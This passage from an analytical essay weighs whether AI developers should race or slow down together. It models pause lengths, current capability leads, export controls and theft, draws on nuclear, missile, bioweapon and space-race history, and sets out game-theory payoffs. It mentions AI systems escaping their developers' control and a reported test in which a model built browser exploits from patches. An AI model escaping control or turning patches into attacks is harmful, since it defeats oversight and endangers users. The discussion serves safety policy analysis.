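| 0% | 37% | 44.8% |

Racing reduces the risk only if the winner's chance of stopping the loser is above about 72%. The same figures apply if the winner can't stop the loser but is certain to make the loser's system safer, so cutting that system's danger by about 72% would also break even. If only the more careful developer would try to stop its rival, the threshold falls to about 62%.

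The winner may also have more than one follower to stop. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier labs in the United States but dozens of strong developers in China. If a winner had an independent 90% chance of stopping each of ten followers, it would have only about a 35% chance of stopping them all. It would do better with measures that work on every follower at once, such as stronger defences or an enforceable law.

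### What a winner could do about the others

Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. For instance, a winner's system could find and repair software flaws before a rival's runaway agents exploited them. But repairs take time to reach users, and attackers can learn from them in the meantime. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model used published security fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human help, although the researchers couldn't do the same with Chrome.

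A weaker model can use a stronger model's repairs to find where to attack. The winner can discover flaws faster than anyone else, but it can't make every hospital and power company install the fixes. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was about six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Defenders therefore have roughly half a year before anyone can download a model with the same hacking skill. That should be enough time to update a browser, but protection against a new disease would also require factories, stockpiles and trained staff.

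A winner could also use its money and prestige to influence the rules. On 29 September 2026, five American AI developers, including Anthropic and xAI, and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company to have an outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Amodei notes that the accord recommends steps similar to Anthropic's earlier commitment to embedded evaluators. This may reflect a leading company's influence, though the order of events doesn't prove it. xAI's signature is encouraging because its safety grades are among the worst. But the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and, as Gan points out, leaves each company free to choose its speed. No Chinese developer signed it. A winner would probably have the least political influence over foreign rivals, which are the ones governments most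 want to beat.

Rivals might give up once they fall far enough behind, as followers do in a patent race, but they haven't yet. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that several major open-weight models matched an earlier proprietary leader about two to six months after that leader's release. None of those leaders had a decisive system, so a developer that did might discourage its rivals more. It could also buy some of them or hire their best staff, if competition authorities allowed it.

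In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If every developer kept such a promise, the first to get close could end the race without threatening anyone.

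But OpenAI itself would judge whether the leader was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI. Its founders distrusted Google enough to start a competitor, so they might not have assisted Google even if it had been ahead. A careless developer also has little reason to make such a promise. The promise would work best between two careful developers, where it matters least which one wins.

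Finally, a winner could use force, for example by disabling its rivals' data centres. Suppose the careful developer wins the race with 5 points of erosion, and an attack would stop the rival 80% of the time but carry a 10% chance of a catastrophic war. The attack would cut the total risk from about 45% to 29%, so even a well-meaning winner might be tempted. But if life under a winner that ruled by force were more than about a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, the attack would increase the expected harm. The winner would also be trusting an extremely dangerous task to a new system it had had little time to test.

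The prospect of force can make the race more dangerous long before anyone wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the more a follower fears the leader's victory, the fewer precautions the leader can take and still win, and a follower that expects to be conquered has good reason to fear it. A state that is losing the race might also attack first. A developer that wants its rivals to race less desperately therefore has a reason to give up some of its means of stopping them.

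### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner mainly hopes that the leader will use its head start to make its own system safer. This works only if the lead is long enough for useful research and the leader slows down. Otherwise the lead only makes the first dangerous system arrive sooner.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how long a stop needs to be. It assumes that the risk is 75% at full speed and that a twelve-month stop at the beginning of the takeoff period would cut this to 40%. These figures imply that each month of safety research removes about 8% of the danger still ahead. The table, calculated for this reference from Gan's equations, covers other stops. It assumes a single project that nobody overtakes and no growth in computing power during the stop.

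| Length of stop | Risk if the stop comes at the beginning | Risk if it comes halfway to the final capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% | 74% |
| 3 months | 66% | 72% |
| 6 months | 57% | 70% |
| 12 months | 40% | 67% |

Capability grows slowly at first, so the project reaches the halfway point only after about 15 of the 18 months. In this model, a leader that saves its lead for a stop at that point achieves much less than one that stops earlier, even though three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By the halfway point, the project has already run the earlier risks, and it has a dangerous system that could escape control during the stop.

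The result depends on how much AI can help with safety research. Gan assumes that safety research proceeds at the same rate throughout, while AI makes capability research about three times as productive by the halfway point. If AI sped up safety research as much, a three-month stop at the halfway point would lower the risk to 60%, compared with 66% for an early stop. Saving the lead for later is therefore reasonable for someone who expects AI systems to do reliable safety research, but anyone who doesn't trust them with that work should want to stop early.

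Either way, the leader must be willing to use up its lead. If it leads by three months but is willing to stop for only one, an early stop reduces the risk by 3 points instead of 9. Its commercial advantage shrinks with every month it stops. Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it believes its lead is significant.

The more careful developer may not know how long its lead is, either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the same score on Epoch AI's index of capability, and Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that Astra was more capable. Anyone could test those models, but a company knows much less about what its rivals haven't released. Since it could lose the race by overestimating its lead, it will probably err towards pausing too briefly.

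### How long the leads are now

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 5-point lead is roughly four months of progress.

It did not last four months. On 17 November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed it second to Fable 5.2 on a different index. OpenAI can't have developed its model in eight days, so it must have been close behind, or even level, when Anthropic set the record. Google was also close, with its Gemini 4 Argon scoring 3 points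 below the leaders in October (Mantell and Stewart), or about two and a half months behind at the average rate of progress.

Chinese developers are further back, but estimates of the gap vary. On 3 December Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had reached a level that a proprietary model first reached 93 days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month estimate by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. In late November Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

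The choice of test explains some of the differences. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, perhaps without meaning to, so public scores may make the followers look closer than they are. Converting points into months is also imprecise. Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 at 8 points and four months, although 8 points would take nearly seven months at the longer-term rate of progress. None of these estimates includes models that companies have not released.

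These leads are short compared with the time that safety research seems to need. A single American company could pause for perhaps a few weeks, or at most about three months, before another American company overtook it. In the calculation from Gan's model, even a three-month pause at the beginning leaves a risk of 66%. If the whole American industry had a nine-month lead over China and paused for all of it, the risk would fall to about 48%. But no single company can use that lead on its own, because its American rivals would have to pause too.

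### Slowing the follower

A leader can also gain time by slowing its rival, and unlike racing, this doesn't require the leader to hurry. In the worked example with a single winner, racing raised the careful developer's chance of winning from 20% to 60% and reduced the total risk from 26% to 23%. Slowing the rival might raise that chance only to 40%, but if neither side cut corners as a result, the total risk would be 22%. If the rival responded by taking more chances and added 5 percentage points to its own risk, the total would be 25%, still slightly below the 26% from doing nothing.

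The United States tries to slow China by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Amodei wants the country to keep those controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The controls can't account for the whole difference, because American companies would have bought a great many chips without them.

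By Gan's formula, a project with one-seventh of the leader's computing power would need about 31 months to complete a takeoff period that takes the leader 18. The leader would finish about 13 months ahead, a much longer lead than the present one. The calculation assumes that both sides start together, devote the same share of their computing power to research, and increase that power at the same rate. It also assumes that the follower has to make every discovery itself.

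That last assumption looks wrong today. Moonshot's model is about three months behind the proprietary leaders by Raschka's measure, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. Amazon doesn't face the export controls, so access to chips can't be the only thing that determines how far a follower lags. Followers can learn from published research and train their models on a leading model's answers (distillation). Ahmed lists both export controls and a crackdown on distillation as sources of pressure on Chinese developers. We can't work out from the present lag how many months the controls have added, because we don't know how far China would have got without them. The controls may matter more later, if progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI researchers at once.

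Chip controls also do little to prevent theft. A follower that steals a finished model avoids the whole cost of developing it and needs only enough chips to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum estimate that AI companies are still far from being able to stop a highly capable state from stealing their models, and Anthropic thinks companies would probably need government help to do so.

The risk of theft makes a long stop harder to use. If a rival had a 5% chance each month of stealing the leader's model, there would be a 46% chance of a theft during a twelve-month stop. The leader could finish its safety work and still face a rival that has the same capabilities but takes none of the precautions. Cutting the monthly chance to 1% would reduce the chance over the year to about 11%. The leader may therefore have to improve its security before it stops, since it has little reason to wait if it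 expects its model to be stolen.

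## What happened in earlier races against a feared rival?

Historians can now compare what governments feared in earlier races with what their rivals were doing. The best records cover four American cases: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, the "missile gap" and biological weapons. In each, whether it made sense to race depends on how close the rival was, how much worse its victory would have been, how much hurrying reduced safety, and how the rival responded.

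### The German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Nazi Germany. German chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938, and many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, finds that American scientists' fear peaked in mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. His warning supported the faster American programme he already wanted.

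The Germans knew about the same possibilities. But at about the time Compton was writing, they concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort they couldn't manage, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept only a modest reactor research programme. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes a conversation among captured German scientists after they heard about Hiroshima, in which Werner Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" was bluffing. Scientists on each side had assumed that the other side shared their judgement of what was possible.

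The Allies discovered their mistake gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he wouldn't accept this as final while any evidence suggested otherwise. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress in February that America was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

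In November 1944 Alsos, an Allied mission that searched captured laboratories, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence". But according to Wellerstein, Goudsmit was less sure at the time, and Groves was not convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in spring 1945.

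Groves wanted proof that Germany had no serious bomb project, and intelligence services can rarely prove that something doesn't exist. The earlier worked example shows how demanding his standard was. In that example, racing cuts total risk by 3 percentage points if a dangerous rival is also trying to build the system, but adds 5 points through safety erosion if there is no such rival. A developer with those numbers should race only if it thinks the rival's project is more than about 63% likely to be real.

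The threshold against Hitler was surely much lower, since a German bomb could have decided the war. Racing in 1942 was therefore reasonable, even though it proved unnecessary. By late 1944 the German threat no longer justified the hurry, but the project also had Japan as a target.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist who left. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why others stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. The majority, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use their work. When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union. Rotblat refuted it, but the chief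 still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. He wrote this account forty years later and may have remembered events as neater than they were, but it suggests that a project of this size can easily continue after the original reason for it is gone.

The race made the project's managers willing to take risks with other people's safety. They tested the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 without warning the people who lived downwind. Germany had already surrendered, but the test had a deadline because Groves wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam.

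The scientists developing the atomic bomb also faced a danger that resembles loss of control over AI. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it almost certainly couldn't, and they were right. But a few people working in secret had to decide for everyone how much risk was acceptable.

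Germany hardly responded to the American programme, because its scientists didn't believe in it. But the Soviet Union, then an American ally, spied on the work at Los Alamos and made an all-out effort after the war to counter American nuclear power, as the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* describes. On 29 August 1949 it tested a copy of the bomb that had destroyed Nagasaki. Soviet scientists could probably have built a bomb without American designs, but it would have taken them longer, so by racing against Germany the United States helped a different rival catch up.

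### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test started an argument in Washington over the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and could be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against it. All eight members present agreed, including Robert Oppenheimer, the chairman, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi.

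The committee gave a determined effort to build the Super a better than even chance of success within five years. It opposed the Super because it thought a weapon with no upper limit on its power would mainly kill civilians, and that America didn't need one. If the Soviet Union built a Super and used it, the committee argued, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

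Six members wanted an unconditional promise not to build the weapon, partly to set an example. Fermi and Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge and thought America could probably detect a foreign test even without inspections.

Teller and other supporters of the Super replied that the Soviet Union was bound to succeed eventually, and that if America held back, it would at best become a second-class power. On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead.

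Soviet documents have since shown that the Soviet Union was also working on a hydrogen bomb. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* dates the first theoretical studies to 1945 and 1946 and the formal order to work on the bomb to June 1948, about a year and a half before Truman's decision. The order came after the spy Klaus Fuchs delivered American designs, which Soviet leaders took as evidence that America might be about to make major advances. America had no crash programme at the time, so the Soviet Union, too, sped up partly because it overestimated its rival. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who joined the work in June 1948, later recalled wanting to make his country "strong enough to ensure peace", according to *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*.

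Truman's announcement still had an effect. In *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov reports that within four days of it a Soviet committee discussed how to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, and that on 26 February 1950 the government ordered a one-megaton bomb by 1954. In November 1952 America tested Mike, the first device of the modern type, which yielded more than ten megatons. A month later Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, told its scientists to "marshal every effort".

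In March 1954, after another huge American test, Bravo, Soviet physicists realised that a much better design than theirs must exist, and they worked it out within weeks. The American tests showed that the search for such a design could succeed, but the Soviets had begun it before Mike.

The Soviet Union seemed to have almost caught up in August 1953, when it exploded the Layer Cake, a bomb designed by Sakharov that a plane could carry. The American Mike device had weighed some 80 tons. But Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that engineers could make the American design almost indefinitely more powerful, but not the Layer Cake. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb like Mike in November 1955, three years after the Mike test.

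The gap could easily have been smaller. Fuchs's 1948 documents included the idea of compressing the fuel with radiation, which became the key to the modern hydrogen bomb. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) argues that Sakharov was well prepared to see the idea's importance, but Beria refused to let Sakharov's group read the documents. Those who did read them chose a simpler scheme that failed.

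In 1952 Bethe assured the American government that whatever Fuchs had told the Soviets about the hydrogen bomb would probably mislead them, while Teller warned that they might be far ahead. Neither man could have known that the Soviets had the right idea in their files and were ignoring it.

#### Would Stalin have exploited American restraint?

In 1989 Sakharov wrote that Stalin and Beria would never have given up the hydrogen bomb. He thought they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and in either case would have tried to "immediately use the stupidity of the enemy". Gorelik agrees, and concludes that Teller judged the Soviet Union more accurately than many of his colleagues did. Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, but he did not help decide its policy.

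Herbert York, who had directed one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, reached a different conclusion about the decision. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and that America would then have started its own crash programme after the Layer Cake test of August 1953. He compares the actual dates of the first full hydrogen bombs with two alternatives.

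| Course of events | First American test | First Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable result of restraint | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible result of restraint | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

York thinks Soviet scientists would probably have tested later without an American success to learn from. Even in the worst case, the two countries would have tested within months of each other. It takes years to turn a first test into a large arsenal, and America had more factories and a large stock of atomic bombs, including a design 25 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb.

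York also sees a possible benefit in a delay, which might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. They were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been, but York thinks they would have had much less than an even chance of reaching an agreement.

Sakharov and York can both be right, because Stalin might have exploited American restraint without gaining much from it. Goncharov's account of what Soviet physicists learned from Bravo supports York's claim that the American tests helped them. But York's dates remain educated guesses, and he wrote knowing that no war had followed. An American president in 1950 could not be sure that the Soviet Union was years away from a hydrogen bomb.

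The competition reduced safety, though it is hard to tell whether haste or ignorance caused the harm. According to minutes from the National Security Archive, the 1954 American test Bravo had a yield of 14 megatons, when its designers had expected between two and eight. They hadn't realised that a common form of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion, a mistake that a slower programme might also have made. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

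In November 1955, clouds forced a Soviet bomber to abandon a test with the hydrogen bomb still on board, as *Sakharovs turning point first Soviet H bomb test* (2014) recounts. Yet even in a race, Soviet designers had deliberately cut that bomb's yield by about half to reduce the danger to people nearby.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans began to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles than they did. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, compares the forecasts American intelligence agencies made in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

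| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, though these forecasts were cautious by the standards of the day. The agencies had already dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme because the Soviet Union was testing fewer missiles than they had expected. When CIA director Allen Dulles presented the new figures to the Senate, hostile senators demanded to know why the threat had shrunk.

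The analysts had little evidence. In February 1959 Khrushchev boasted that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the CIA accepted this as fact. A year later it still hadn't identified a single launch site. The Soviet Union kept testing its first missile, so analysts assumed that it would build many. But the missile was cumbersome, so Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

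Self-interest may explain part of the error. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, gave the highest forecasts for 1962 and 1963, while the Army and Navy preferred the low end of the range. But the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, also chose the high end for the period up to mid-1961. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* describes how newspapers credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of launchers and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

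Satellite photographs corrected the error quickly. A new intelligence estimate in September 1961, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force still disagreed and expected about 250. The estimate also confirmed that the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, so the danger to America's allies had been real all along.

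Kennedy's administration knew by late 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour, but it went on to plan a force of about a thousand Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, and the crisis that followed brought the two countries close to nuclear war. He was probably trying in part to offset the American lead quickly, though historians also give other motives, including the defence of Cuba.

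In 1963 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union wasn't trying to match American numbers but was "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority" (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963). By 1972, when the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers, the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States. It had about 1,600 intercontinental launchers, including some under construction, and America had 1,054.

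Soviet leaders might have built a large force even without the American build-up. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1974 that American forecasts of Soviet forces had repeatedly been too low during the 1960s. The intelligence agencies had earlier overestimated those forces, when Soviet leaders were bluffing, and then underestimated them once the Soviet build-up was real.

Haste also killed people. In October 1960 Soviet engineers were repairing a fully fuelled missile prototype on the launch pad. Safety rules required them to drain it first, but Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, was pressing for an early launch. The missile exploded and killed Nedelin and dozens of others.

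### Biological weapons

Biological weapons provide the strongest evidence that a rival may not match a country's restraint. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, ordered the American stockpile destroyed and limited further research to defence. His advisers thought that the weapons were too slow and unpredictable to have much military use, and that nuclear weapons would deter an attack. Some scientists also warned that American research would teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or possessing such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

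The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). From the early 1970s the government built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian research institutes where scientists worked on smallpox, plague, anthrax and other diseases. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but didn't learn its true size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American intelligence had therefore underestimated this programme, after overestimating the Soviet missile programme during the missile gap.

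Soviet leaders may have expanded the programme partly because they didn't believe that Nixon had given up the weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged their doubts by using a double agent to tell them, falsely, that America was continuing its work in secret. But ambitious Soviet biologists also wanted money for modern laboratories, and the military wanted new weapons. Nobody has shown that the expansion depended on the deception.

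The expansion was dangerous even though the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

Sakharov's warning about Stalin therefore came true under Brezhnev, but with biological weapons. This is a serious problem for any government that hopes its rivals will copy its restraint. But the case doesn't show that America should have kept racing. The Soviet programme was decades old in 1969, so American competition hadn't prevented it. An American stockpile couldn't have stopped the leak at Sverdlovsk, and American laboratories could have had leaks too. America also kept its nuclear deterrent and its defensive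 research, so it lost little when the Soviets cheated.

A leading AI developer that stopped alone would probably give up more than a country that abandoned biological weapons. Its systems earn money, and they might bring a military advantage that those weapons never offered.

### Deadlines in the space race

The race to the Moon wasn't for a weapon, but it produced two fatal accidents within three months, and investigators studied both closely. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the American astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch-pad rehearsal for the flight later named Apollo 1. NASA's review board found vulnerable wiring, flammable material in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and a hatch that the crew couldn't open quickly.

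The spacecraft had arrived at the launch site with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers issued another 623 change orders afterwards. The board wrote that the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". Its formal findings dealt with engineering and management, not with the Soviet Union. But the flight director Gene Kranz recalled in a memoir telling his staff that they were "too gung-ho about the schedule".

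On 24 April 1967 the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. The official commission blamed the crash on the main parachute, which had stuck in its container. This finding doesn't explain why the Soviet Union put a man in the spacecraft after serious failures in all three attempts to fly it without a crew. In *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), the historian Asif Siddiqi describes the political pressure to fly.

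Such pressure can also come from sources other than a rival. In 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger against the advice of engineers who feared that the cold would damage its seals, and seven people died.

After the fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft. It still reached the Moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline. The Soviet Union also had to stop its crewed flights for 18 months, so NASA lost little of its lead by pausing. The accident killed three people but left the programme intact, so NASA was able to learn from it.

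### How well the cases fit AI

These races are famous partly because the fears turned out to be wrong, so they probably make racing look worse than a fair sample would. Governments have also been surprised by rivals who were closer than expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. York points out that most atomic scientists had correctly predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would take four or five years, but officials had forgotten or never known this.

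The United States might have missed the Soviet test. According to Holloway (1996), the Soviet Union didn't announce it until Truman had, and the system that detected it had been set up only after urgent efforts. The cases therefore support gathering better intelligence about rivals more clearly than they support a general rule that rivals are weaker than they look.

The four races are not independent of one another, because the same two superpowers appear in three of them and some of the same people, such as Oppenheimer and Teller, took part in more than one. Races that never started are also missing, because a government that decides not to build something leaves fewer documents and attracts fewer historians.

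Judging these races by the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 introduces another bias. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, the build-up before it would look like one of the worst decisions in history. Instead, some people credit the arsenals with keeping the peace. The same decisions could have led to either result, and nobody can rerun the crisis to find out how likely each was.

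AI also differs from a bomb in the kind of danger it creates. A hydrogen bomb does most of its harm when somebody decides to use it. American leaders feared what Stalin might do with a Soviet bomb, and hardly worried that Soviet engineers might be careless. In the race models' terms, they acted on enmity rather than a safety gap. We can therefore learn more from the historical cases about racing to keep superintelligence out of a dictator's hands than about racing to prevent an accident.

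Deterrence made it easier to accept being second. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee could recommend restraint because America would still have been able to retaliate. If a rival's AI gave it a decisive advantage within months, the country in second place might have no such protection, which is a reason to race that didn't apply then. But retaliation is no use against an AI system that has escaped its developer. A second country that hurries to build a similar system doesn't deter the first system, and may lose control of its own system.

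The physicists who worried about setting fire to the atmosphere could calculate the answer from well-tested laws of nature, and they had most of three years to check it before the first test. Even so, in 1954, weapons designers with much more experience badly misjudged the power of the Bravo test because they had overlooked one reaction. AI developers can't yet calculate whether a new system will stay under control, so they depend much more on testing, and a close race leaves them less time for it.

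## Could rivals slow down together instead?

A joint slowdown can lower the risk whichever developer wins, and even if winning doesn't stop the loser, provided that everyone complies and safety researchers use the extra time well. A developer that races for the sake of safety, by contrast, has to be right that it is more careful than its rival and that winning will stop the rival.

In the earlier worked example, racing cut the total risk from 26% to 23%, while a joint slowdown cut it to 13%. But the rival might agree to slow down and then cheat. If cheating leaves the careful developer with only a 5% chance of winning, and the rival's hurry raises its own risk to 35%, the total risk is 33.5%. That is higher than if the rival had been certain to win at its old pace. Even so, the agreement is safer than racing as long as the chance of cheating is below about 49%. If the careful developer noticed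 the cheating early enough to keep the total risk at 28%, that threshold would rise to about 67%. So a slowdown doesn't require complete trust, and it requires less if each side can detect cheating sooner.

### Which game are the rivals playing?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so a rival's promise to slow down doesn't change its choice. In an assurance game, each developer prefers to slow down if the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of a race to AGI wrongly assume a prisoner's dilemma. They start with the payoffs those supporters seem to have in mind and then correct them twice. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state.

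| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first correction lowers the value of a two-sided race, partly because much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous. Researchers can test a model for hidden goals or for the ability to build weapons, but the results are of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind its rival.

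The second correction lowers the value of racing alone, because being one step ahead may not let a state dominate the others. It might need AI at level 30 while its rival is still at level 15, and the rival can narrow such a gap by theft or sabotage. Very rapid self-improvement by the state's AI could produce a large enough lead, but would make the state more likely to lose control of that AI.

With the payoffs in the last column, a government unsure of its rival would still race, because racing gets it 1 rather than 0 if the rival races and 3 either way if the rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only if a dominant strategy must be strictly better than the alternative whatever the rival does.

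This is an assurance game only if racing alone is worse for a state than slowing down together. The paper's reasoning supports this, since a state that races alone can also lose control of its system, but the paper counts that danger only when both sides race. If racing alone were worth 2, a state should slow down whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

Supporters of racing can also reply that if the rival is going to race anyway, holding back lets it win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on a state's influence over its rival, and they don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

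Whether a state should hold back depends on how much doing so would influence its rival. If the rival always races when the state races, the payoffs in the last column make holding back the state's better choice when the rival would follow its restraint more than a third of the time. If the rival would hold back a quarter of the time even against a racing state, it has to follow more than half the time. According to the paper, only the order of its payoffs means much, so these thresholds are illustrations. The influence can also be zero, as it may have been when the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban.

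Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but set aside the possibility that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a two-sided race could be worse than losing, and the rivals would be in a different game again. Two comparisons determine which game they are in.

| | Racing together is better than losing | Losing is better than racing together |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing alone is better than slowing together** | Prisoner's dilemma: race whatever the rival does | Chicken: race only if the rival will give way |
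| **Slowing together is better than racing alone** | Assurance game: do what the rival does | No dilemma: hold back whatever the rival does |

Aschenbrenner's view of treaties fits the prisoner's dilemma, but the heads of two leading laboratories have described an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when somebody asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

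A company's statement that it would slow down if its rivals did is weak evidence that it would. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, because it gains when its rivals slow down even if it keeps racing. Agreeing to outside inspections is better evidence, since a company that planned to cheat wouldn't want to be inspected.

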